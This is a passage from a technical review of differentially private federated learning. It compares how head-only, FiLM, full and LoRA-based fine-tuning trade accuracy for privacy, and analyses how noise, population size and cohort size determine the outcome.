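Song and colleagues updated every weight in the network. In 2023, Tobaben and colleagues repeated the coarse FLAIR task at ε = 2 but trained fewer parameters. They tried training only the head (the last layer) and training the head together with FiLM's scale and shift values.

They also tried two larger networks, ResNet-50 with 23.5 million weights and the vision transformer ViT-B with 85.8 million. The scores below are macro average precision. The ResNet-18 result for all weights comes from Song and colleagues.

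| Network | Trained part | Without privacy | ε = 2 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | All weights | 62.1 | 44.3 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-18 | FiLM and head | 59.7 | 51.9 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Head | 57.9 | 47.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | All weights | 72.3 | 52.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50 | FiLM and head | 70.2 | 51.3 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Head | 60.5 | 50.4 | 10.1 |
| ViT-B | All weights | 72.9 | 49.7 | 23.2 |
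| ViT-B | FiLM and head | 74.7 | 57.2 | 17.5 |
| ViT-B | Head | 70.0 | 59.0 | 11.0 |

On ResNet-18, FiLM was 2.4 points less accurate than full training when neither used differential privacy, but 7.6 points more accurate when both did. It also reduced each update from over 11 million numbers to about 17,000. At four bytes per number, a phone would send about 66 kilobytes per round instead of 45 megabytes.

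The paper gives two different scores for the record that this result beat. The score is 44.3 in the text, which Song and colleagues had published, but 47.2 in a caption, which is Tobaben and colleagues' own result for training only the head.

Training only the head gave the most consistent accuracy loss, between 10 and 11 points on all three networks. The paper describes this as a relative drop of around 10%, but the drop calculated from its scores is 16% to 18%. On ResNet-18, FiLM lost less accuracy than training only the head.

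The best non-private score was 74.7, from ViT-B with FiLM, and the best private score was 59.0, from ViT-B with only the head trained. The loss from adding privacy was therefore 15.7 points when the best method was used in each case. The same comparison for ResNet-18 gives a loss of 10.2 points, from 62.1 to 51.9. ViT-B, the larger network, scored higher both with and without privacy but lost more points when privacy was added.

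A better pretrained network can offset much of the loss from privacy. Private ViT-B with FiLM had an overall average precision of 89.2, slightly above the 88.8 of Song and colleagues' non-private federated ResNet-18. On the macro score, the best private model came within about three points of that ResNet-18. With ViT-B, the head was 1.8 points better than FiLM on the macro score but 3.3 points worse on overall average precision.

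The obvious explanation for these results is that training fewer weights adds less total noise. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, while clipping caps the length of the update however many weights are trained. For a given clipping bound and noise multiplier, the noise vector is therefore about 26 times as long when training all of ResNet-18 as when training only FiLM and the head.

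The number of trained weights can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. ResNet-50's head has about 35,000 weights, so the noise vector is about 26 times as long when all the weights are trained as when only the head is. Yet full training scored 1.9 points higher than training the head alone. Noise does little harm in directions that barely affect the network's output, so judging the damage by the number of weights overstates it.

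Small differences in this table may not mean much, partly because each FLAIR result comes from a single run. ResNet-18 was pretrained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and the two larger networks on a version with about 21,000 classes, so ViT-B's advantage may come as much from its pretraining data as from its size. For the private runs, the team kept the client learning rate that had worked best without privacy and tuned only the server's, so a fuller search might have found better private results. They tested only one adapter, FiLM, and the findings may not apply to LoRA.

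Tobaben and colleagues ran the same comparison on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 and Federated EMNIST. They divided CIFAR-100's photographs among 500 artificial clients with 100 images each. Federated EMNIST contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, grouped by the 3,400 people who wrote them. The researchers used ε = 8 because ε = 2 would have required too much noise with so few users. Each cell below gives the accuracy without differential privacy, then with it.

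| Dataset and network | Head | FiLM and head | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 63.3% → 27.1% | 69.8% → 18.3% | 72.8% → 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 84.6% → 50.8% | 90.2% → 40.2% | 90.8% → 41.2% |
| EMNIST, ResNet-18 | 65.4% → 58.0% | 74.0% → 66.3% | 78.4% → 65.5% |
| EMNIST, ViT-B | 72.7% → 62.6% | 78.6% → 68.4% | 80.5% → 69.7% |

On CIFAR-100, training all of ResNet-18 gave the highest accuracy without differential privacy but the lowest with it. Training only the head went from the lowest accuracy to the highest. Even the best private model lost 34 points of accuracy, at a privacy budget that gives users very little protection.

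Accuracy losses were much smaller on EMNIST than on CIFAR-100. Training only the head gave the worst accuracy on EMNIST, both with and without privacy. Handwriting looks very different from ImageNet's photographs, so the frozen features fit it poorly and adjusting them helps. The smaller losses are more surprising, because CIFAR-100's images are much more like the pretraining data. EMNIST has almost seven times as many users, which probably mattered more than this similarity, though its fewer classes and simpler images may also have helped.

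### Choosing between the head and the whole network

A developer could try every option to find the best one, but each attempt on the private data uses some of the privacy budget. *Pretrain-DPFL* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared head tuning with full tuning, and a 2025 revision added a rule for choosing between them before the main training starts.

Their setting is closer to a group of hospitals than to a phone network. Ten clients hold artificial splits of a standard image dataset, and each adds noise to its own update. The privacy guarantee protects single images, so their values of ε can't be compared with those for FLAIR.

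The rule covers any schedule that trains only the head for the first T₁ of T rounds and the whole network after that. Setting T₁ = T gives pure head tuning, and T₁ = 0 gives full tuning. Jin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average squared gradient over the run, a standard measure of how far training still is from settling. It has the form

E₀ + E₁T₁ + E₂(T − T₁).

E₁ is the cost of a round of head tuning, and it reflects what the model misses while most of its weights are frozen. E₂ is the cost of a round of full tuning, which includes the noise in all the other weights. Head tuning wins if E₁ is smaller than E₂, and full tuning wins if it is larger. (The paper states this correctly for Gaussian noise, but its discussion of Laplace noise has the two cases the wrong way round.)

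The formula is linear in T₁, so its minimum is always at one end of T₁'s range. According to this analysis, training the head first and then the whole network never outperforms the better of two simpler strategies, training only the head or training the whole network from the start.

The condition becomes more concrete for Gaussian noise when all clients have the same budget. After dropping the terms that the paper treats as negligible, head tuning wins when

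2(G₁² + G₂²) < c² · p · ξ² · T · N · log(1/δ) / (d²ε²).

On the left, G₁ and G₂ are bounds on the size of the gradients during head tuning and full tuning. On the right, p is the number of weights outside the head, ξ is the clipping bound, N is the number of clients, d is the total number of training images, and c is a constant from the noise formula. Halving ε quadruples the right side, which favors head tuning. Larger networks and longer runs also favor head tuning. Doubling the amount of data cuts the right side to a quarter of its size, which favors full tuning.

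To apply the rule, the clients estimate six quantities, such as the gradient sizes, over five training iterations. They send these estimates to the server under a separate privacy budget of ε = 0.01.

Jin and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. They trained for 128 rounds, with privacy budgets of ε = 0.3 to 0.8 for Gaussian noise and 25 to 50 for Laplace noise. For the mixed schedule, they tried switching after a quarter, half and three quarters of the rounds and kept the best result. With a small convolutional network, the rule predicted that head tuning would work best on CIFAR-10 and full tuning on Fashion-MNIST. With ResNet-20, which has about 1.1 million weights, it predicted full tuning for CIFAR-10. They report that the predicted strategy had the highest accuracy in each setting. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.8,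 for example, full tuning reached 83.66%, which they describe as 8.19% better than the next best strategy.

Jin and colleagues attribute the ResNet-20 result to the network's greater capacity, which they say reduces the relative effect of noise. In their own condition, however, a larger p favors tuning only the head. ResNet-20 has twice as many weights outside the head as the small network, but they clipped its gradients at 5 instead of 15, so p · ξ² is about 4.5 times smaller. The lower clipping bound may explain the switch to full tuning better than the architecture does.

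The 2024 version of the paper reached a different conclusion about the same network. Its experiments used privacy budgets from ε = 1 to 9, and the results included these CIFAR-10 accuracies, listed by network size.

| Network | From scratch | All weights | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 33.7% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 27.6% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 27.1% | 41.4% | 64.5% |
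| ResNet-34 | 22.1% | 35.6% | 63.8% |

Here, training only the head beat full tuning by eight points on ResNet-20, even though full tuning should do better at looser budgets. Something other than ε must have caused this, perhaps the clipping bound or another training setting. Even for a given network and dataset, neither option is reliably better, so a developer who copies the choice from a published experiment also needs to check that the other settings match.

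Network size had a clearer effect. Head tuning's advantage over full tuning grew from 8 points on the two smallest networks to 28 on ResNet-34, where full tuning updates 21.3 million weights and head tuning updates about 5,000. On Fashion-MNIST, full tuning was one point better than head tuning on the small network but 35 points worse on ResNet-34.

Pretraining could lower accuracy when the whole network was fine-tuned under a strict privacy budget. On images of tissue from colorectal cancer, ResNet-20 at ε = 3 reached about 46% accuracy when trained from scratch, 41% when pretrained and fully fine-tuned, and 66% when pretrained and fine-tuned only in the head.

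Jin and colleagues also compared the weights of models trained with and without noise over the course of training. With full tuning, the distance between the two sets of weights kept growing, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while with head tuning it stayed stable. Successive updates to the whole network were almost at right angles to each other, which suggests that noise had largely obscured any consistent direction. Updates to the head still shared some direction.

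This also explains why full tuning is sensitive to the length of training. At ε = 5, its advantage over training from scratch had almost disappeared by 500 rounds. Head tuning's accuracy changed much less with the number of rounds, so a developer has less need to tune that number.

The more accurate models were also easier to attack. Jin and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on the updates of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. The attack ranked a random training image above a random image from outside the training set 57% of the time for the model trained from scratch, 65% for full tuning and 66% for head tuning, where guessing would give 50%. All three had the same formal privacy guarantee, but the model trained from scratch was only 24% accurate, compared with 69% for head tuning.

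### Prompts and medical images

An even smaller change is to freeze all of a pretrained model's weights and train only a prompt, a short series of input vectors. *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Prompt Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on Caltech101, a collection of images of everyday objects, with the classes divided among ten clients. In its method, DP-FPL, each client trains its own local prompt in a compressed, low-rank form.

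| Method | Without privacy | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 94.5% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| FedOTP | 97.1% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| FedPGP | 95.2% | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| DP-FPL | 96.1% | 95.7% | 95.3% |

DP-FPL lost less than a point of accuracy at privacy budgets far stricter than the one used for FLAIR, but its task is much easier. Each client has a personalized model, which is scored only on the classes in that client's data. A FLAIR model has to work for users whose data it wasn't trained on and recognize things that few users photograph. Some of DP-FPL's accuracy may also come from the pretrained model rather than the clients' data.

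*Advances in APPFL* (2024) used medical datasets that were naturally divided between clients, including skin images from six clients for melanoma classification. Accuracy fell as the privacy budget became stricter, and the size of the drop varied with the task and the model.

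## How many users does a strict privacy budget need?

Training all 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18 for 5,000 rounds at ε = 2 requires about half a million users to keep the noise in each round no larger than the largest update that clipping allows. Training only 17,000 weights requires about 20,000 users. The same calculation gives the most likely explanation for why one FLAIR experiment at ε = 2 lost 17.8 points and another lost about half a point.

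### The length of the noise

The noise in each coordinate of the averaged update has a standard deviation of zC/n, where z is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping bound and n is the cohort size. With d trained weights, the squares of these noise values add up to about d(zC/n)², so the noise vector has a length of about

zC√d / n.

The average update can't be longer than C. It reaches C only if every client's clipped update has that length and they all point the same way. If 5,000 updates of length C pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about C/√5,000, or 1.4% of C. The average of real updates has a length somewhere in between.

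C scales the limit on the update and the noise equally, so the ratio z/n matters more for learning than z alone. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noise-batch ratio. The privacy noise usually matters more than sampling error, the ordinary randomness of training on a sample of the data. In the experiments of *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), the privacy noise was 37 to 103 times as large as an upper bound on the sampling error in image classification, and 26 to 192 times in language modeling.

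A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the update, because independent noise points in a new direction each round. Over 100 rounds, a consistent update adds up to 100 times its length, while the noise adds up to only about 10 times its length.

### What determines the noise multiplier?

The noise multiplier depends on ε, δ, the number of rounds T and the sampling rate q, which is the cohort size n divided by the population N. A central-limit approximation from *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) makes the relationship easy to see. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives it in this form:

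μ = q√(T(e^(1/z²) − 1)).

Here μ measures the total privacy loss. The whole run is about as private as a single noisy sum with a noise multiplier of 1/μ. At ε = 2, μ is about 0.50 if δ is eight in a million and 0.45 if δ is one in a million.

When z is well above 1, e^(1/z²) − 1 is close to 1/z², and the formula simplifies to

z ≈ q√T / μ.

In this range, doubling the sampling rate or quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the noise multiplier. Halving ε also roughly doubles it, because μ falls by about half.

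When z is near or below 1, the exponential grows so quickly that a small change in z offsets a large change in q. For example, 5,000 rounds at ε = 2 with a sampling rate q of 0.5% need a noise multiplier z of about 1. Raising the sampling rate tenfold increases the multiplier to about 8, but lowering it tenfold only reduces the multiplier by about half.

### Simulating a larger cohort

Song and colleagues trained only 200 FLAIR clients per round to save computation, and multiplied the noise by 200/5,000 to match a cohort of 5,000. The privacy accountant calculates the sampling rate from the larger number, called the noise cohort.

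Granqvist and colleagues used the same method throughout their benchmarks. In their language-model runs, for instance, they trained 100 clients per round with a noise cohort of 5,000. To test the method on CIFAR-10, they compared larger cohorts against smaller ones with scaled-down noise. Accuracy was almost the same, so they expect 100 clients with a tenth of the noise to perform about as well as 1,000 clients.

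They set two conditions for using a noise cohort:

- The small cohort must be large enough to give a good signal when there is no noise.
- The noise cohort must be a realistic size for the intended deployment, because a real system would need that many clients per round to match the result.

The population can also be hypothetical. Granqvist and colleagues assumed a million users in every private benchmark, regardless of the dataset's size. They consider this reasonable if the finished product is likely to reach at least a million devices.

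A simulation of this kind can also underestimate accuracy, because an average over 200 clients represents the population less well than an average over 5,000. McKenna and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024 examples and calculated what larger batches would achieve. They expected this method to understate the benefit of large batches.

### Two FLAIR runs at ε = 2

Song and colleagues (2022) and Granqvist and colleagues (2024) both fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on the 17 coarse FLAIR classes, with ε = 2, 5,000 rounds, 200 clients per round and a noise cohort of 5,000. But Song and colleagues based their privacy accounting on the dataset's 41,131 training users, while Granqvist and colleagues assumed a million users.

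| | 2022 run | 2024 run |
|---|---|---|
| Population used for accounting | 41,131 | 1,000,000 |
| Sampling rate | 12% | 0.5% |
| Expected rounds per user | 608 | 25 |
| Approximate noise multiplier | 20 | 1 |
| Noise length, 11.2 million weights | 13C | 0.67C |
| Noise length, 17,000 weights | 0.52C | 0.026C |
| Macro average precision without privacy | 62.1 | about 62 |
| Macro average precision with privacy | 44.3 | 61.5 |

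Neither paper gives its noise multiplier, so the values here are estimates. The central-limit formula gives 17 for the 2022 run and 1.0 for the 2024 run. Song and colleagues used the moments accountant, introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which gives a looser bound and would have required a multiplier of about 22. The 2024 run used a newer numerical accountant, which should give a value slightly above 1.

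The noise was about 13 times as long as the longest possible average update in the 2022 run, and about two thirds as long in the 2024 run. The difference comes from how often each person is sampled. With 5,000 clients per round, each person would take part about 608 times in a population of 41,131, but only about 25 times in a population of a million.

Population size is the most likely cause of the difference, but other settings also differed. Song and colleagues adapted the clipping bound to track the 10th percentile of update lengths, while Granqvist and colleagues fixed it at 0.1. The server's learning rate was 0.02 in the 2022 private run and 0.1 in the 2024 run. Song and colleagues had also tried 0.1 in their search, so the lower rate may have been a response to the greater noise rather than a separate cause of the loss. The 2022 scores come from the test set and the 2024 scores from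 the validation set, though the non-private scores from the two years are nearly identical. Running either setup with both populations would show how much of the difference comes from population size.

A large assumed population doesn't guarantee a good result either. SCAFFOLD, an algorithm designed to correct for differences between clients, scored only 51.6 on FLAIR with the same ε and the same million users.

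The 2024 result is a forecast of what a company with a million similar users could achieve. It doesn't show that anyone trained an accurate model on FLAIR while guaranteeing its users ε = 2. If a server drew 5,000 of the 41,131 real users in each round and added the same noise, ε would be far above 10.

By contrast, the 2022 model comes close to its stated guarantee even for the users in the simulation. Each simulated round sampled 200 of 41,131 users with a noise multiplier of about 0.8, which gives an ε of roughly 3.

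### Population and cohort size

The reason the 2022 simulation came so close is that, when z is well above 1, the cohort size has almost no effect on the noise in the average. Substituting z ≈ q√T/μ into the formula for the noise length, with q = n/N, makes n cancel:

noise length ≈ C√(dT) / (μN).

A larger cohort divides the noise by a larger number, but it also makes each user take part more often, which requires proportionally more noise. These effects cancel, so only a larger population, a looser privacy budget, fewer rounds or fewer trained weights can reduce the noise in the averaged update.

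Setting the noise length equal to C gives a rough estimate of how many users a privacy budget needs. These figures are for 5,000 rounds and a δ of one in a million.

| ε | Users for 11.2 million weights | Users for 17,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 2 | 530,000 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 14,000 |

The choice of C as the noise length is arbitrary. The 2022 FLAIR model learned a good deal with noise of length 13C, and an easier task may tolerate more noise than a harder one. The table is more useful for comparing settings than for predicting whether a particular model will work. For example, halving ε roughly doubles the number of users needed, as does training four times as many weights or running four times as many rounds.

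The figures also hold only if the cohort is large enough. At ε = 2 and 5,000 rounds, sampling about 2% of the population each round brings the noise within about 3% of its minimum. This agrees with a rule McKenna and colleagues cite, that the batch size at which returns start to diminish grows roughly as N√(ε/T).

For the 41,131 FLAIR users, 2% is about 820. Increasing the cohort from 200 to 1,000 would reduce the noise by about a quarter, and a further increase to 5,000 would reduce it by only another 2%. Song and colleagues report that larger cohorts learned faster and generalized better, but the formula suggests that most of this benefit comes from the first few hundred clients. With a million users, 2% is 20,000, so quadrupling a cohort of 5,000 would still reduce the noise by about a fifth.

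McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the noise-batch ratio for many combinations of population, batch size and ε. Increasing just one of these had diminishing returns, while increasing batch size together with either population or ε kept lowering the ratio.

They also trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights from scratch, adding different amounts of noise. With 100 million people and ε = 1, more computation stopped helping much once the model had about 114 million weights. For a model with a billion weights, they suggest using data from a billion people at ε of about 10. They made these estimates for pretraining and left fine-tuning to future work. Fine-tuning probably needs far fewer people, because a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs.

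The calculations so far assume random sampling. With correlated noise, privacy depends on how many times any one device can take part. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of cohort size for this case, with 10 million devices and a privacy budget equivalent to ε of about 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

Daly and colleagues held the total number of contributions fixed, so larger cohorts meant fewer rounds. Larger cohorts also had a better ratio of cohort size to noise multiplier, but the ratio dropped suddenly whenever the total grew enough that some device had to take part one more time. With 10 million devices and 6,500 per round, for example, training can run for about 1,538 rounds before any device has to take part twice. They recommend stopping just before such a drop.

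They also warn that as cohorts grow, adding more users speeds up learning per round by less and less, so a developer who keeps enlarging cohorts and cutting rounds will eventually lose accuracy. The best balance depends on the model. They tested only one configuration per model, so they have not yet measured the best cohort size in training.

A large user base helps only to the extent that the system can spread participation evenly across it. Google's older system for training its keyboard models had to use whichever phones were available. In 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, one phone could contribute up to eight times. Its newer system collects encrypted data from 11.8 million phones before training starts, then schedules their contributions evenly, so no phone contributes more than three times. For the same privacy guarantee, the newer system needs a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead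 of 9.54.

### Face recognition with ten million users

*Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many users a larger image model would need. The model turns each photo of a face into 128 numbers, called an embedding, so that photos of the same person have similar embeddings.

Training such a model usually involves adding a head with a separate set of weights for every person. With 10 million people, the head would have 1.28 billion weights, compared with 23.8 million in the rest of the ResNet-50 network. The server would have to add noise to all of them.

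Their method, DP-FedEmb, avoids this by randomly grouping users into sets of 32 each round. Each group trains the shared network together with a temporary head that covers only its own members, then discards the head. The server applies clipping and noise only to the group's update to the shared network. Forming these groups requires the users' data to be in a data center, so the method as tested doesn't suit training where the data stays on users' phones.

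The team started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on DigiFace, a dataset of synthetic faces. The main experiments treated each of 9,047 identities as a user and ran for 800 rounds with 2,048 users per round. The team measured recall, the percentage of matching pairs that the model recognizes when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 non-matching pairs.

| Training | Recall on validation faces |
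|---|---|
| Central, without privacy | 75.6% |
| DP-FedEmb without noise | 79.1% |
| DP-FedEmb with noise | 72.6% |

The noisy model has ε = 3.90 only in a hypothetical population of 10 million, with about 131,000 users in each round, 64 times as many as in the simulation. The extrapolation assumes that accuracy doesn't fall when the cohort and the noise multiplier grow in proportion.

Adding noise to DP-FedEmb lowered its recall by 6.5 points, or about 8%. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as less than 5% because they compare the 72.6% recall with noise to the 75.6% from central training, which did worse than DP-FedEmb without noise.

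If ResNet-50's recall was near zero before fine-tuning, private training on the faces kept about 92% of the non-private gain. Other ImageNet-pretrained networks in the study had a recall below 0.6% before fine-tuning.

A larger population also reduces the number of users needed per round, because each person takes part less often. The team estimated that DP-FedEmb would need about 98,000 users per round from a population of 3 million, or 57,000 from a population of 10 million, to reach an ε below 10 with recall within 5% of central training.

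The conference version of the paper gives an ε below 2 instead of below 4. The team later found that, in calculating ε, it had overlooked how adding or removing one person can change a whole group's update, which can double the effect on the sum. The corrected version defines neighboring datasets by replacing a user instead of adding or removing one, so its ε isn't directly comparable with FLAIR's.

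In a separate experiment with 98,960 identities and no hypothetical population, recall was only 19.8%, even at a loose ε of 24.9. Relative to the clipping bound and the number of groups, the noise was about 35 times as large as in the extrapolated experiment. The two scores may also come from different networks, since the paper names ResNet-50 for this run but gives a weight count that matches the much smaller MobileNetV2. Without noise, MobileNetV2 reached 68.9% on the smaller set of faces, so the network probably explains only a small part of the difference.

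### Does the number of trained weights matter?

According to the formula for the noise length, training fewer weights should help. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) found this effect with 96 institutions, where the guarantee protected each institution as a whole. A convolutional network with about 500,000 weights, trained from scratch, did no better than chance. Training a small head on a frozen pretrained network reached 85% of the non-private accuracy on images and 81% on text. However, the successful models were also pretrained, so training fewer weights may not explain the whole improvement.

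Other experiments have found that large pretrained models can do well under differential privacy, even when training updates many weights. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) offers an explanation. In its experiments on privately fine-tuning large language models, a few directions accounted for most of the gradients, so noise in the remaining directions may do little damage.

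Suppose only 100 directions matter in a network with 11.2 million weights. The noise in those directions has a length of zC√100/n. With the 2022 FLAIR run's noise multiplier (z) of 20 and noise cohort (n) of 5,000, that is 0.04C, compared with 13C for the whole noise vector. If the number of weights doubled but still only 100 directions mattered, the noise in those directions would stay at 0.04C.

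The paper proves a version of this for convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Under additional conditions on how the gradients are spread across directions, the bound on the error doesn't depend on the number of weights. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the proof is only a possible explanation for results with neural networks. Noise in a direction where it is harmless near the pretrained weights may also become harmful after thousands of noisy steps.

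*Privately Learning Subspaces* (Singhal and Steinke, 2021) presents private algorithms for finding a small set of directions that contains most of the variation in a dataset. If a server could find such directions for the gradients, it could discard everything outside them, including the noise there. But finding the directions uses part of the privacy budget, because they depend on the users' data.

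The face-recognition experiments suggest that whether training fewer weights helps depends on the amount of noise. Xu and colleagues froze part of ResNet-50, cutting the trained weights from 23.8 million to 15.5 million. The partly frozen network did worse at low and moderate noise levels and better only at the highest, where both versions did poorly. Xu and colleagues also tried MobileNetV2, which has about 2.4 million weights. Noise lowered its recall by 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 was still more accurate.

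The FLAIR results fit this pattern. With 41,131 users, FiLM did better than training every weight of ResNet-18 at ε = 2. With an assumed population of a million, training every weight scored 61.5, above the 59.7 that FiLM reached without privacy. A developer with tens of thousands of users may therefore do better by training few weights, while one with a million may lose accuracy by doing so.

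## Why does low-rank adaptation suffer from privacy noise, and what helps?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA.

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16. Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 8,192 weights each, so LoRA trains 16,384 weights, or 1.6% as many. With the same clipping bound and noise multiplier, the norm of the noise vector is an eighth of what it is when training the whole matrix.

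LoRA has sometimes lost a great deal of accuracy in small federations, although it should suit private training. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Swin-B, a vision transformer with 88 million weights, across eight clients. With ordinary LoRA, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 83.2% without privacy to 56.0% at ε = 1. The usual explanation is that LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, which causes problems when noise enters them and when the server averages them.

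### Noise in both factors

If training adds noise N_B to B and N_A to A, their product becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A.

The two middle terms grow in proportion to the noise, and the last one grows with its square. Suppose the noise that ends up in each entry of both factors has standard deviation σ, which depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Each entry of N_B·N_A is a sum of r products of independent draws, so its standard deviation is σ²√r. Noise added directly to the full matrix would have standard deviation σ. At rank 8 the two are equal when σ is about 0.35, and above that the last term alone is larger than the noise from full training. Liu and colleagues simulated this for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and found that LoRA disturbed the matrix less than full training did at low noise, and more at high noise.

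Each factor also appears in the other's gradient. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, then, ignoring the scaling factor, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Noise in one factor therefore distorts the next update to the other, which Liu and colleagues call gradient coupling. LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values, so that BA is zero and training begins from the pretrained model. Because B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so A receives only noise in the first private step.

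### Averages of products

A server that averages the clients' B and A matrices separately does not get the average of their corrections, which are the products BA. Suppose the matrices are single numbers. One client has B = 1 and A = 3, and the other has B = 3 and A = 1. Both corrections are 3, so their average is 3. But B and A each average 2, so the server's correction is 2 × 2 = 4.

For two clients, the average of the products minus the product of the averages is

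(b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂) / 4,

which is −1 in this example. It is zero whenever the clients agree on either factor. Uneven data tend to make it larger, because they pull the clients' factors further apart. Several remedies rely on this formula and keep one factor identical across clients during each round.

### What the remedies change and what they give up

**FFA-LoRA**, introduced in 2024, gives every client the same random A, freezes it and trains only B. The noise then enters only through N_B·A, and the server's average is exact. But a frozen A of rank 8 responds to only 8 random directions out of 1,024 in the input, and training B can't add more. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, prove that, under certain assumptions about the inputs, this restriction leaves an error that further training can't remove.

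**RoLoRA**, also from 2024, trains B in one round and A in the next. All clients share the frozen factor during a round, so averaging stays exact, and both factors can learn, but each trains in only half the rounds. Noise from different rounds can still multiply together, because the new A multiplies a B that contains noise from earlier rounds.

**LA-LoRA**, which Liu and colleagues proposed in February 2026, alternates between the two factors within each round. A client takes 20 local steps, updating B in the odd steps and A in the even ones, so each update can respond to the latest version of the other factor. Liu and colleagues state that this eliminates the N_B·N_A term, but that is true only of a single step. After one noisy update to each factor, the product contains all four terms again. Clients also finish the round with different versions of both factors, so LA-LoRA loses the exact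 averaging of FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA.

LA-LoRA's other component is a filter that smooths the noisy gradients. It replaces each entry with a weighted average of five neighboring entries, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. This cuts the standard deviation of independent noise almost in half. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it happens after the client adds the noise. But smoothing also shrinks the signal unless neighboring entries have similar gradients, and they may not, because the order of the features inside a network is largely arbitrary. Shuffling the entries before smoothing would show whether it matters which entries are neighbors.

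**AS-LoRA** (Kim et al., May 2026) chooses which factor to train in each layer each round. It scores each factor by the squared length of its gradient minus a penalty for curvature. This score estimates how much one step would reduce the loss. The server averages the scores over clients and past rounds, then picks a factor at random, increasingly favoring the higher-scoring one. All clients train the same factor in a given layer, so averaging stays exact.

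The extra scoring makes training more complicated, and the evidence for it is mixed. Kim and colleagues first compared four fixed schedules, such as training B for one round and then A for two, on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language-understanding tests. No schedule was best on every task, but the best and worst were less than a point apart on each. However, they report that AS-LoRA beat earlier federated LoRA methods by up to 7.5 points on GLUE.

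Kim and colleagues also prove that choosing a factor causes no additional privacy loss if the scores depend only on gradients that already contain noise, because the choice is then post-processing. If a client scored the factors with its raw gradients, the choice could reveal something about its data.

In **FedPower**, which Tran and colleagues also published in May 2026, the server multiplies each client's B and A, clips the product and averages the results. This avoids the mismatch caused by averaging B and A separately. The average of several rank-8 matrices usually has a higher rank, so the server compresses it before the next round using power iteration, which multiplies repeatedly by the matrix to find the directions in which it is strongest. Near the end, the server adds noise to both factors, then makes the rows of A perpendicular to each other and gives each a length of 1. The noise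 in B therefore keeps its original size in the product, whatever the noise in A.

When the server added the noise made a large difference. At ε = 3, FedPower's average score on GLUE was 85.2%. Adding noise before the factorization gave 83.7%, and adding it to the finished factors gave 60.6%. The factorization lengthened the server's aggregation time by 9%. Doing it only every fifth round reduced that increase to 2% and lowered the score by 0.1 points.

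FedPower needs a server that clients trust, because the server handles each client's factors before adding noise. Ordinary secure aggregation would not work, since it would reveal only the sums of the factors, and the server needs the product of each client's factors. Clients could multiply the factors themselves, but for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix at rank 8, they would have to send 64 times as many numbers.

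Stacking the clients' factors into larger matrices also makes the aggregate exact, though the rank grows with the number of clients. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) does this, lets each client choose its own noise level, and gives noisier adapters less weight. The weighting improves the shared model but rewards clients for accepting less privacy.

### Results on images

Liu and colleagues tested LA-LoRA on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has about 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They divided each dataset very unevenly among eight clients (Dirichlet α = 0.1), four of which took part in each of 100 rounds. Each client added its own noise, and the privacy guarantee covered individual images. These are the results for Swin-B, where DP-LoRA means ordinary LoRA with both factors trained together.

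| Method | CIFAR-100, without privacy | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | Tiny-ImageNet, without privacy | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-LoRA | 83.2% | 56.0% | 81.4% | 30.2% |
| FFA-LoRA | 81.7% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| RoLoRA | 83.3% | 67.9% | 81.0% | 43.9% |
| LA-LoRA | 84.2% | 74.6% | 82.6% | 60.7% |

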